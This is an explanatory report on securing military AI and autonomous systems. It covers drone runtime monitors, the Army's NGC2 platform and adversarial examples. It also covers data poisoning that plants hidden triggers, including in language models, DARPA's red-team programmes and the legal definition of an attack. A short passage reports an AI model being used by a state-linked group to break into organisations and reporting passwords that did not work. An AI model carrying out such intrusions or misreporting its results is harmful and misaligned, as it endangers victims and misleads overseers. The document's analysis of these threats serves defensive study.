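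The monitor has to act early enough for the vehicle to stop before a boundary it must not cross. A drone that flies at 40 metres a second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared needs 200 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second and the drone takes half a second to respond, it needs another 24 metres, so the monitor has to override it at least 224 metres from the boundary. Bulusu points out that a payload alters how a drone handles, and that software tuned for the old weight can make it unstable. If the payload cuts the braking to 3 metres per second squared, a monitor that still acts at 224 metres will let the drone cross the boundary.

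A monitor can also fail because its inputs are wrong. If it takes its position from the same spoofed satellite signal as the autopilot, it will not detect the error, so it needs at least one independent source, such as inertial sensors. An opponent may even try to trigger the monitor by making the drone appear to be outside its boundary. Circling for a minute while the drone compares its sensors is therefore better than landing at once, unless the drone is exposed to enemy fire.

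*UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* presents runtime monitoring as more accessible than full proofs and as a remedy for some of MAVLink's weaknesses. It also describes a kind of attack that threatens HACMS-style software and monitors when either is used alone. This is a good reason to combine them, since partitions protect the monitor from the software it watches, and the monitor can flag a properly authenticated order that partitions would let through. In 2025, a behaviour monitor was still only planned for Cofer's drone software.

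### Working without headquarters

A vehicle that loses its link follows its programmed lost-link behaviour, but its computers can keep working on other tasks. TechRadar's *‘Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity’* interviews Andreas Hellander, head of Scaleout, which sells software for this purpose. In his design, a disconnected computer keeps running the last approved model and stores its detections until the link returns. It does not retrain itself during a mission, because nobody could check the result before the vehicle used it. In a demonstration with the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors, recognition software ran on an onboard computer at −18°C without a connection. That shows the hardware can work in the cold, but not how well the model recognised anything.

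Stored data can take a long time to send. On a link that carries one megabit a second, an hour of video recorded at 4 megabits a second takes four hours to send, while five hundred detections of one kilobyte each take four seconds. The vehicle should send the detections first, each marked with the time it was made, so that headquarters doesn't mistake a truck seen five hours ago for one that is still there.

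Hellander favours a mix of central and local control, and his account of the trade-off is sensible, though he has a commercial interest in one side. A central system has strong computers and a consistent picture, and gives commanders one place to approve models and set rules. Losing it, or the link to it, removes much of this at once. Local computers respond faster and keep working alone, but each has only a partial picture that grows stale. Two groups that can't communicate may attack the same target, or each leave it to the other.

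Central control is also the easiest way to update models. Hellander suggests running a new model alongside the old one, without letting it act, before an operator approves it. Even then, an update should go out in stages. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike took millions of computers offline. A force that sends an update to 20 of its 400 vehicles first would lose only those 20 to such a mistake. Each update needs a signature, and also a version number that only goes up, so that an opponent can't reinstall an old signed model with a known weakness. Vehicles that were out of contact during an update will still have the previous version, so headquarters needs a record of which model each one was running.

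Withdrawing permission to use a model is harder than updating the model, because a disconnected vehicle can't receive the order. Suppose headquarters discovers at noon that its model sometimes mistakes ambulances for trucks. It can stop every connected drone within seconds, but a drone that lost contact at 11:00 with permission to use the model for six hours can keep using it until 17:00. A one-hour permission would have expired at noon, but it would also cut short a three-hour supply run out of contact. The time limit can differ by function, with days for navigation and minutes for choosing targets.

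### Equipment that cannot be upgraded

Some vehicles are too old for these protections. Their makers may have lost the source code or gone out of business, or the processor may lack the capacity for cryptography. DARPA's Assured Micropatching programme, which included the MRZR test, developed tools to repair software when only the compiled program survives. A separate encryption unit between an old vehicle's radio and its computer can protect the link without changing either, but it adds weight, uses power and requires another set of keys. In HACMS, the mission computer similarly shielded the flight computer.

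Where no such unit fits an old vehicle, the other vehicles should still accept only authenticated orders. For example, if a ground station has to send unauthenticated orders to ten old supply vehicles, the 90 newer ones should refuse them. The ten can carry water on routes behind the lines, where a forged order would do little harm.

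## How is military AI software tested and hardened?

The partitions that held in the helicopter protect one computer at a time. A headquarters runs dozens of programs from different suppliers, most of them without formal proofs, so its owner has to find their faults by testing.

### The Army's command platform

The US Army is replacing its older command and control systems, which each did a single job such as directing artillery, with one platform called Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2). Anduril, an American weapons and software company, developed the prototype with the data company Palantir and other partners under a contract worth about $100 million. On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote in an internal memo that the Army had to treat it as "very high risk".

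BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*, a Reuters report, describes a system in which any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and nobody logged what users did. Outside companies' applications were running without an Army security assessment. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities still awaiting assessment. Someone who stole one soldier's account could therefore have read everything on the platform, and without logs the Army could not have worked out what they had seen.

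Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. A Palantir spokesperson said nobody had found vulnerabilities in Palantir's own platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, said the memo was part of a process for sorting and reducing such risks. According to Collins (2025), the Army says it has resolved them. In these replies, neither the companies nor the Army denied that the prototype had the faults in early September. Palantir's reply covers only its own part of the prototype, and the Army has not published any retest results.

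According to The Washington Times (2025), a December draft of Congress's annual defence bill would have withheld half the platform's development money until the Army showed that it worked. In one trial that year, the testing division met 11 of its 13 critical objectives.

*Army's new battlefield command system ready to scale* (Terrill, 2026) describes the largest test, a ten-day exercise with some 10,000 participants at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026. The Army then declared the command system ready for wider use, starting with a corps headquarters later that year, although the general whose division had used it called it "functional but not optimized", according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026).

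By then the platform had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* reports that every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers use it, and that security teams keep scanning afterwards. Vendors that can't meet the requirements are kept off the platform. These checks address the memo's complaint about unvetted applications. Officers also told Axios that monitoring tools had detected odd behaviour in one application during recent testing and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether somebody had compromised it. Axios does not report what they found.

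Automatic quarantine limits the damage an intruder can do, but it also removes a tool that somebody may need. If each of 40 applications had a 1% daily chance of a false alarm, the headquarters would lose at least one on about a third of days. The Army would need different rules for different applications, because losing a planning tool for an hour is a nuisance, while losing the application that tracks friendly vehicles during an artillery barrage could be fatal.

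Some soldiers at Fort Irwin temporarily lost access to parts of the platform because of connection problems. Others kept maps on whiteboards, mainly because they were still learning to use the tablets. The whiteboards are a good safeguard, though an unplanned one, because they share no battery, network or software with the tablets. An earlier version required troops to type long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles, until commanders had the vendors change it to a single login. That was probably the right decision, since soldiers tend to get around checks they can't carry out under fire, but a tablet that stays logged in is also more useful to whoever captures it.

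The Army has become more dependent on a common data layer since the memo. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that the Army tested parallel versions from Anduril and Lockheed Martin in two divisions, then chose Anduril to lead a common data layer. A common layer lets the Army enforce one set of access rules everywhere, but a fault in it can reach every unit that uses it.

### Altered inputs and poisoned training data

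Code scans look for programming errors, but a model without any can still misclassify an adversarial example. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), Matt Turek of DARPA gives the example of a sticker that makes a model classify a tank as a school bus.

A much simplified example shows how a change too faint to see can do the same. Suppose a program multiplies each of 150,000 brightness values in a picture by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "truck" if the total is above zero. The weights average 0.01 in size, some positive and some negative, and a particular truck scores 4. An opponent who knows the weights can shift every value by 0.004, about one step on a 256-step brightness scale, in whichever direction lowers the total. The score falls by 0.004 × 0.01 × 150,000 = 6, to −2, so the program no longer answers "truck".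 Random noise of the same strength would typically move the score by less than 0.02, because the small shifts mostly cancel. A model can therefore pass tests in dust, rain and poor light and still fail against an opponent.

Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker slips mislabelled or doctored examples into the training data and the model learns a false rule from them. The rule may apply only when a particular marking appears, in which case the model does well in every test without that marking.

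A large training dataset gives less protection against poisoning than one might expect. In October 2025, Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and the result may not carry over to image classifiers, but the finding suggests that checking a fixed percentage of the data isn't enough.

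The main remedy is to know where each training example came from and drop any from sources nobody can vouch for. This makes the model less accurate on rare objects. If an army has 400 pictures of an unusual missile launcher and 300 come from an unverified website, dropping those 300 leaves 100 for training, and the model will probably miss more launchers.

### What hardening costs

Adversarial training means altering pictures to fool the model during training and teaching it the right answer for each one. If developers build each attack in seven small steps, training takes about eight times as much computing as ordinary training. A team at MIT led by Aleksander Madry published the standard version of this method in 2018.

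A certified bound goes further, because it is a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. One method adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. In a simplified form, if the noise has strength σ and a share p of the copies get that answer, the answer is safe against any change smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts the share into a number of standard deviations. With σ at 0.25 and 97.7% of copies in agreement, R is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon tested this in 2019 and used 100,000 noisy copies to certify each picture. A group at Princeton designed a bound for stickers, which covers each part of the picture in turn and compares the answers.

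| Method | Right on normal pictures | Right under attack | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.2% | 3.5% | Nothing in particular |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8%, in tests | Faint changes across the whole picture |
| Noisy copies | 67% | 49%, proven | Any total change below 0.5 |
| Covering parts in turn | 83.9% | 62.1%, proven | One square sticker over 2% of the picture |

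The top two rows use small pictures of ten kinds of object and the bottom two use photographs of a thousand kinds, so rows can be compared only within each pair. Adversarial training has improved since 2018, and by 2024 the best published models, trained on very large numbers of computer-generated images, correctly classified about 94% of normal small pictures and 74% of attacked ones.

Whether adversarial training is worth the lost accuracy on normal pictures depends on how often an opponent attacks. On the 2018 figures, it reduces the total number of mistakes only if the opponent has altered more than about 16% of the pictures the model sees. But that calculation treats all mistakes as equal. An opponent will save altered pictures for the vehicles and hours that matter most, so a commander might reasonably accept many small errors to avoid a few disastrous ones.

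The certified bounds are also smaller than they sound. In the third row, the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every colour value, where each value runs from 0 to 1. Turning a single grey pixel white is a change of 0.87, which is more than the proof covers. The sticker bound in the last row deals with that problem, but it fails if the sticker is larger than the designers assumed. It also requires running the model dozens of times per picture, which may take too long on a drone with a small computer.

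Input checks look for signs of tampering in the picture without changing the model. Their main drawback is false alarms. On a camera that takes 30 frames a second, a check that wrongly flags 1% of normal frames would raise 18 alarms a minute. Requiring several suspicious frames in a row reduces this, although fog or glare can affect many frames together. Checks that compare the picture with a cleaned-up copy also tend to fail against attackers who prepare for them, and such attackers have beaten twelve kinds of picture-cleaning. Comparing the camera with a thermal sensor is more robust, because paint that misleads the camera seldom makes a truck's engine look cold.

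None of these methods stops prompt injection, which exploits the way language models read rather than errors in recognising objects.

### From GARD to SABER

DARPA's earlier programme on this problem, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), funded new defences and a public test bed, Armory. Researchers could use Armory to try their defences against known attacks and then change the scenario, according to DARPA (2021). Such testing matters because many published defences had worked only against the attack their designers had in mind. In 2024 DARPA passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's AI office and wound the programme down.

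Turek called GARD's defences state of the art. Even if they are, it is unclear how they would perform in combat. *SABER*, DARPA's summary of the successor programme, states that the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown", because researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks in controlled conditions.

SABER, short for Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness, is meant to build a red team that attacks complete military systems in the field. The plan has four months of preparation, nine months of exercises on a self-driving ground vehicle, nine on a drone, and a short wrap-up. Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that testers had focused too much on the model. An opponent could also interfere with the surroundings, the sensors, the data or the links between them. The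 testers will have different amounts of inside information in different runs, which should show how well secrecy works as a defence.

Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, gives the score the programme will use for its red team:

R = 1 / (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C).

Here P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, scaled so they can be added, and the three weights θ sum to one. DARPA wants R to be 40% above its starting value by the last experiment on each system.

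Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and an attack slows a vehicle from 20 to 12 kilometres an hour, so P is 0.6. If T and C are both 0.8, R is 1/0.7, or about 1.43. The red team could reach its 40% by slowing the vehicle to 4 kilometres an hour, or by halving the time and cost while the vehicle still drove at 12. A higher score would therefore not necessarily mean that the vehicle had become easier to stop, so readers would need to see P, T and C separately.

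For the drone, the slides list the rate of failed missions as the measure of performance under attack. Using that rate in the formula would lower the score as attacks got better, so DARPA presumably means the rate of successful missions under attack.

According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the programme covers models that classify or detect things, but not large language models. Bidders could assume that the vehicles work independently rather than in groups. The programme excludes attacks on command posts and work to improve defences, though the testers will report their findings to the owners. SABER may therefore show that a vehicle is weak without showing which repair would work.

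No measured results are available yet. DARPA announced the programme in March 2025, but GovContractFinder's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) dates one award to February 2026, and Kitware (2026), a software company that will develop physical attacks for the tests, announced its two-year contract only in May. If the schedule started in February, the vehicle exercises would run until about March 2027 and the drone exercises until the end of that year. Much of the outcome may never become public, since SABER is a Secret programme and DARPA must approve every publication. DARPA could release overall failure rates without publishing a list of working attacks on American vehicles, which it has good reasons to withhold.

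### Fewer testers for more complicated weapons

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which Congress created in 1983, is the Pentagon's internal check on its weapons and reports to lawmakers every year. In January 2025, *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025) reported the office's finding that testers lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate weapons against AI, cyberattacks and electronic warfare. New testing manuals, including one on AI-enabled systems, were intended to help.

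Four months later Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's civilian staff to 30. It had 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled. He argued that much of its work was redundant and expected to save $300 million a year. In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported on the result. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) summarises its findings. The office had removed 90 of the 173 programmes on its oversight list. Even so, the workload grew from roughly 1.6 programmes per civilian to 2.8, assuming no new programmes joined the list. Staff told the GAO that they now oversaw weapons outside their expertise, and the gaps included electronic warfare.

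Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* points out that the GAO found a risk but did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with a hidden fault. The list of programmes is also shorter partly because some of the 90 had finished testing, merged or ended. The cut in staff is harder to dismiss, because the auditors' evidence could not include a fault that nobody had detected.

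DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) still calls for "significant and sustained investments" in test facilities for software, AI and electronic warfare. DOT&E argued in an earlier plan that dedicated operational tests alone can't cover the complexity of AI, and that testers also need data from development and later use. The Army is developing NGC2 in roughly this way, with continuous scans and repeated trials, but the Army and its suppliers do most of the checking, which makes independent testers more important.

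### AI as attacker and defender of code

AI can do some of this checking. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, had seven teams build programs that searched 54 million lines of open-source code for flaws and repaired them without human help. Together the programs found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws already in the code. The average cost per task was about $152.

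That would help with a backlog like the one in Chiulli's memo. If an engineer needs half an hour for each of the 600 or more unassessed vulnerabilities, assessing them all takes at least 300 hours, and a program that filtered out the harmless ones could save much of that time. But the military also has to test every repair, and software upgrades on older weapons can spend more than a year in testing, while an attacker who finds the same flaw with the same tools can use it as soon as the exploit works.

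Britain's AI Security Institute tests how well AI models can attack a simulated company network, where a complete intrusion takes 32 steps, using a fixed amount of computing. GPT-4o, released by OpenAI in 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. That version of the model failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial control system, but by May a newer version had done so in some attempts. Models released since then are likely to do better.

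These results don't measure attacks on weapons. The simulated networks had no defenders watching them, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. The networks also ran fairly ordinary software that is well covered in models' training data, whereas a missile battery's software is mostly secret and an attacker may only be able to reach it through an authenticated radio link. The institute counted the steps models completed, but a military attacker needs a particular effect at a particular time.

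The results apply much more directly to the organisations around the weapon, because suppliers, repair depots and many headquarters run ordinary office networks, and cooling plants use industrial controls. There is also some evidence from real networks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had got into a few of them. According to the company, the model did most of the work itself, but some of the passwords it reported obtaining did not work.

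### Do tests combine software and physical attacks?

Very few public tests combine attacks on AI models with physical, cyber and electronic attacks. In his March 2025 slides, Bastian wrote that no work had yet done so and that the Defense Department had no place to test these attacks together. Academic research has a similar gap. In *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems*, a preprint from November, Choi, Alfeld and Ma (2026) point out that most studies attack one component and don't follow the error through the system's later decisions.

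The effect of a false reading can depend as much on a system's decision rules as on the component that produced it. A cautious self-driving car may stop for an obstacle that isn't there, while one that prefers to overtake drives round it. Choi and colleagues suggest that designers could make a system more robust by changing its decision rules as well as its models, but have not yet tested this.

Crossed Swords, an annual exercise run by the NATO-accredited centre CCDCOE, trains cyber operators alongside special forces who act on physical sites in the same scenario. It mainly trains the attacking side, and public accounts don't include measurements of how much the physical part added to the cyber part.

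The July exercise at Fort Irwin had many of the conditions needed to test a combined attack, including an opposing force, heat, dust, long distances and a live command network. Army Cyber Command assessed the platform's defences alongside its testing over the past year. The Army has not said publicly whether anyone attacked the network while the opposing force was attacking the troops. Tanks and snipers fired blanks, so no command post was destroyed by shellfire. DARPA's 2017 helicopter test included a cyberattack during flight, but jamming was outside its scope.

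Some of the equipment for joint tests exists. DOT&E supports a network that links real and simulated forces in the air, on land, at sea and in space, together with cyber and radio effects. Testers can simulate the destruction of a server or relay mast repeatedly without buying replacements, provided that live tests confirm the simulated damage is realistic.

Testers of a combined attack also need to run each attack separately for comparison. Suppose a group of drones completes 95% of its missions undisturbed, 80% under a software attack and 70% under jamming. If the two attacks did not reinforce each other, about 59% of missions should succeed under both (0.95 × 80/95 × 70/95). If only 30% did, that would be evidence that one attack was disabling the safeguard against the other. With 20 missions in each of the four conditions, the gap would be about six missions, small enough that chance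 could account for part of it, and most exercises run a scenario only once or twice.

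## How can a commander tell an attack from a malfunction, and who may then act?

Unlike testers, who know which runs include jamming, a commander whose drones stop communicating has to work out whether the cause is an attack or a malfunction, often within minutes and while the best evidence is still aboard the missing aircraft. Some responses suit either cause, but others make sense, or are lawful, only if an enemy is responsible.

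### Why the two look alike

A drone may stop responding because of an enemy jammer, a loose antenna, a flat battery, a friendly jammer switched on without warning, or a supplier's decision. Ukrainian crews, for example, at first mistook the Starshield restrictions for a weather problem. Kunertova borrows the sociologist Charles Perrow's term "normal accident" for a failure in which small faults in a tightly connected system combine in a way nobody foresaw. Like a careful intrusion, such a failure may leave no broken part to find.

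Attackers can also make an attack look like a malfunction. Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, changed the speed of the centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant while the plant's operators saw recorded readings from normal operation. By outside estimates, it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Centrifuges of that type often broke down anyway, so the staff could attribute the failures to ordinary faults.

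US Senator Gallego (2026) sees a motive for doing the same to autonomous weapons. If an American weapon caused a serious incident, other countries might restrict US access to their bases or airspace, so an opponent might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon to cause one. The opponent would gain most if everyone blamed American carelessness. No such case is publicly known, but the incentive is plausible.

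Faults can look like attacks too. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported it as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five. Ground radars, which worked separately from the satellites, never detected a missile. The cause was probably sunlight reflecting off clouds.

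### Sixty-seven alarms and 18 attacks

Suppose, with invented figures, that a force records 1,000 lost links in a year, 20 caused by attacks and 980 by faults. Its software raises an alarm for 18 of the attacks (90%) and, by mistake, for 49 of the faults (5%). Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or 27%, are real, because faults are so much more common than attacks. An officer who looks only at the 90% and 5% rates might think the alarm is nearly always right.

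A second sign can change this if it is independent of the first. Suppose a receiver on its own mast, with its own power supply, monitors for unusual radio noise. It detects noise in 15 of the 18 attacks that raised an alarm, and in 2 of the 49 faults that did. When the alarm sounds and the receiver detects noise, 15 of 17 cases, or 88%, are attacks. When the alarm sounds and the receiver detects nothing, 3 of 50 cases are attacks. Requiring both signs would miss 5 of the 20 attacks, so it makes sense for a drastic response but not for simple precautions.

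The general rule is

odds after the sign = odds before × (share of attacks that show it ÷ share of faults that show it).

The odds start at 20 to 980. The alarm multiplies them by 18 (0.9 ÷ 0.05), which gives 18 to 49. The receiver then multiplies them by about 20, which gives about 15 to 2.

If the receiver were replaced by a second program that reads the same link records as the first, a corroded connector that garbles those records would probably set off both. The 49 false alarms would remain, and the chance of an attack would still be 27%. Even if the second program cleared four of those false alarms, the chance would rise only to 29%. The officer would see two warnings and feel much surer, with almost no reason to. Physical signs can also share a cause with a link failure, as when a thunderstorm breaks a link and raises the noise at the mast.

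How often an alarm is right depends as much on the share of lost links caused by attacks as on the software. In a heavily jammed sector where 200 of 1,000 losses are attacks, the same software would be right in 180 of 220 alarms, or 82%. Staff therefore need separate figures for the front and for a training range.

| What the staff notice | How it could happen without an enemy | Separate evidence to look for |
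|---|---|---|
| Many vehicles lose contact together | The supplier's whole network is down | Whether distant users of the same service are affected |
| Strong radio noise | A friendly jammer or a storm | The friendly units' transmission log, the weather report |
| Satellite and inertial positions disagree | A failing sensor | Other vehicles nearby, or a map matched to the camera picture |
| A valid order that nobody remembers sending | An operator's mistake | The ground station's own record |

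The first row is the easiest to misread. If the two dozen Navy boats that went adrift off California in 2025 had done so near a hostile coast, it would have looked like an attack.

### Acting before anyone is sure

At a 27% probability of attack, a commander can switch to a backup link, stop new launches, save the logs and let the other vehicles follow their lost-link procedures, since these steps also help against a fault. At 88%, it is reasonable to change keys, move crews and warn neighbouring units. But if the force retaliated after every alarm in the example, 49 of its 67 responses would be to malfunctions.

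A commander can be certain that somebody jammed the link without knowing who did. During a war, a local commander can usually attack a jammer once a unit has located it. American standing rules of engagement also oblige commanders to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. Striking the territory of a state that is not yet at war is a decision for a government, which will need much better evidence than an alarm.

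Participants in Kunertova's workshop ranked that government's possible responses to the imagined Baltic drone attack by their potential for escalation. They preferred diplomatic action and electronic warfare, followed by kinetic strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons. They thought that using a nuclear explosion's electromagnetic pulse to disable electronics over a wide area would be highly escalatory and politically unacceptable over NATO territory. Kunertova concludes that escalation depends on the choice of target, the damage and the casualties, whether or not the weapon uses AI.

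Kinetic strikes may have ranked ahead of cyber operations because shooting down a drone is familiar and visibly limited, whereas a cyber operation may spread or reach into the opponent's own networks. The ranking is weak evidence of what governments would do. The workshop was off the record, so outsiders can't check who argued what, and its participants faced no consequences for a wrong choice. The scenario also took the attack as given, while a real commander would have to establish that one had occurred.

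When drones entered Poland in September 2025, allied aircraft shot some of them down and Poland called for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, while officials still disagreed about whether the drones had strayed. Neither step required settling that question, because a drone over a Polish town is dangerous either way and consultation commits nobody to a reprisal.

### The American rules

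The main US policy, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), lists coding errors and human mistakes alongside jamming, spoofing, decoys, cyberattacks and infiltration of suppliers in its definition of failure. Designers therefore have to limit unintended strikes whatever the cause. This is sensible because the weapon may have to react before anyone has diagnosed the problem.

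The directive requires evidence that a weapon works against an opponent who adapts. It also requires protection against tampering and intrusion that matches the harm an unauthorised party could do. Operators must have clear information about the system's status and a clear way to switch functions off. After fielding a system, the armed services must keep checking whether changes call for new tests. DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, does much of the independent evaluation, and the Pentagon has cut its civilian staff to 30.

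A weapon must also finish its engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further instructions from its operator. A drone with no link can't contact its operator, so it has to break off. A spoofed drone may not detect that it has left the area.

Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the phrase has no agreed definition, and American diplomats said in 2016 that it was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the circumstances. This standard doesn't require constant control. Most weapons that select and engage targets by themselves need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. A substantial change in the algorithms,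 or in the countermeasures the enemy is likely to use, requires a new review.

Some weapons are exempt from the review, and the deputy secretary can waive it in urgent cases. One exemption covers human-supervised defences that protect crewed sites or vehicles from saturation attacks. These weapons must react quickly, but they can also make fatal mistakes. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen, with no known enemy interference.

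The directive does not cover unarmed vehicles or software that is not a weapon system. A decision-support system that proposes targets may therefore not be covered, even though an opponent could mislead it with one false report. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon system. The directive would then cover these systems, but a lot of ordinary office software would also have to go through weapons review.

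The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive by 3 September and a review every year after that. Later accounts of the rules, including Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, still described the 2023 text. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through review, so outsiders will find it hard to judge how much a new text matters.

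The memorandum defines "AI incident response" to include both malfunctions and attacks. It also requires contracts or other means to ensure that no company or adversary can disable a military AI system, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This would remove one possible cause from the commander's list, but only for AI. It would not have helped Ukraine with Starshield, because Starshield is a communications service and the order may have come from the American government.

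A revised targeting doctrine, approved in April, describes as a possible future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. The official was describing current practice, so both can be right. With the systems the doctrine describes, though, the person monitoring would have to notice that an enemy was misleading the software while it was already acting.

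Congress's defence act for 2025 requires yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Its act for 2026 ordered a department-wide policy on AI security, including threats such as poisoned data, and security requirements for suppliers. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, describe a provision for the following year's bill that would keep humans in authority over lethal force. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a committee approved the rules, but this does not make them law.

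### NATO, Britain and the United Nations

NATO's 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI commit members to systems that people can switch off if the systems behave in unintended ways. These commitments are political, and each member applies them through its own rules. Britain's 2022 policy opposes weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement". A 2024 British directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, assigns responsibility for AI risks to named senior people. Like the American text, these documents cover how to build and supervise systems but give a commander little help in deciding whether a silent drone is broken or jammed.

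Fakti.bg, relaying The Washington Post, reports that American and Russian diplomats removed the requirement for "predictable" and "reliable" operation from the UN's draft rules in September 2026. They also removed a human check of certain AI-identified targets before a strike. That check matters because a person comparing the target with other evidence is one of the few safeguards that works against both faults and deception.

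### When is interference an attack?

The word "attack" has two legal meanings. Within a war, the rules that protect civilians from attacks apply to an operation only if it counts as an attack. Between states that are not yet at war, the UN Charter permits force in self-defence against an "armed attack".

The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which applies in wartime, defines attacks as "acts of violence". Israel's government lawyers hold that a cyber operation is an attack only if it is expected to cause physical damage. France also counts an operation that stops a system from providing its service, even temporarily, and the International Committee of the Red Cross counts one that disables a computer. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study of international law in cyberspace, reports that its experts were divided, and that most of them counted loss of function as damage if physical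 parts had to be replaced.

| Interference | If only physical damage counts | If loss of function counts |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming a link for ten minutes | Not an attack | Arguable |
| Erasing a satellite terminal's software | Not an attack, unless parts need replacing | An attack |
| Taking over a drone and crashing it | An attack | An attack |

The Viasat modems are a borderline case because the company said a reset would restore them but still shipped replacements. A link that serves only military drones is a lawful target under either reading. The definition matters for networks that civilians share, like Viasat's, because a commander who launches an "attack" must weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain. If the operation is not an attack under the narrow reading, the commander owes civilians only a more general duty of care.

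The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks that justify self-defence, while the United States accepts a lower threshold. Few lawyers would regard a brief loss of contact with one drone as enough. Proof is a separate obstacle. In 2003 the court considered a mine that had damaged an American frigate in the Gulf in 1988, and other mines with matching serial numbers from an Iranian ship. It found this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". A software alarm would probably be weaker evidence.

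Wilson and Donnelly, in *Artificial Intelligence, Drones and Cyber Warfare*, want to define an act of war by the kind of target or the attacker's intent instead of by physical effects. Malicious code in the navigation software of a drone swarm would then be an act of war even if it never did anything. They imagine an intruder who alters the targeting model so that the drones strike civilians. A state would understandably not want to wait for that, but the strike itself would already meet the existing test. The proposal would therefore lower the threshold for war only in cases where no harm has yet occurred, which seems unwise because investigators then have the least evidence to distinguish sabotage from spying or a programmer's mistake.

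### Who answers for a hijacked weapon?

If an enemy takes full control of a drone and flies it into a hospital, the enemy is mainly responsible because it chose the target. The drone's owner may still be at fault, since a commander who launched an armed drone knowing that it accepted unauthenticated orders took an obvious risk with other people's lives. The commander's criminal guilt is much harder to establish, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and there is no known court ruling on a hijacked autonomous weapon.

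Partial interference is harder to judge. Suppose a spoofed signal shifts an armed drone by three kilometres and the drone's own software then picks a target there. The enemy moved the drone but did not choose the target, and the owner had approved a different place. Just Security describes a similar problem without enemy interference. A brigade sends a swarm against a particular tank formation, which scatters during the 20 minutes before the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt single tanks and break the law of war, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible. The targeting doctrine makes commanders responsible for "priorities, effects, and timing" but does not settle how much of an enemy's deception they should have foreseen.

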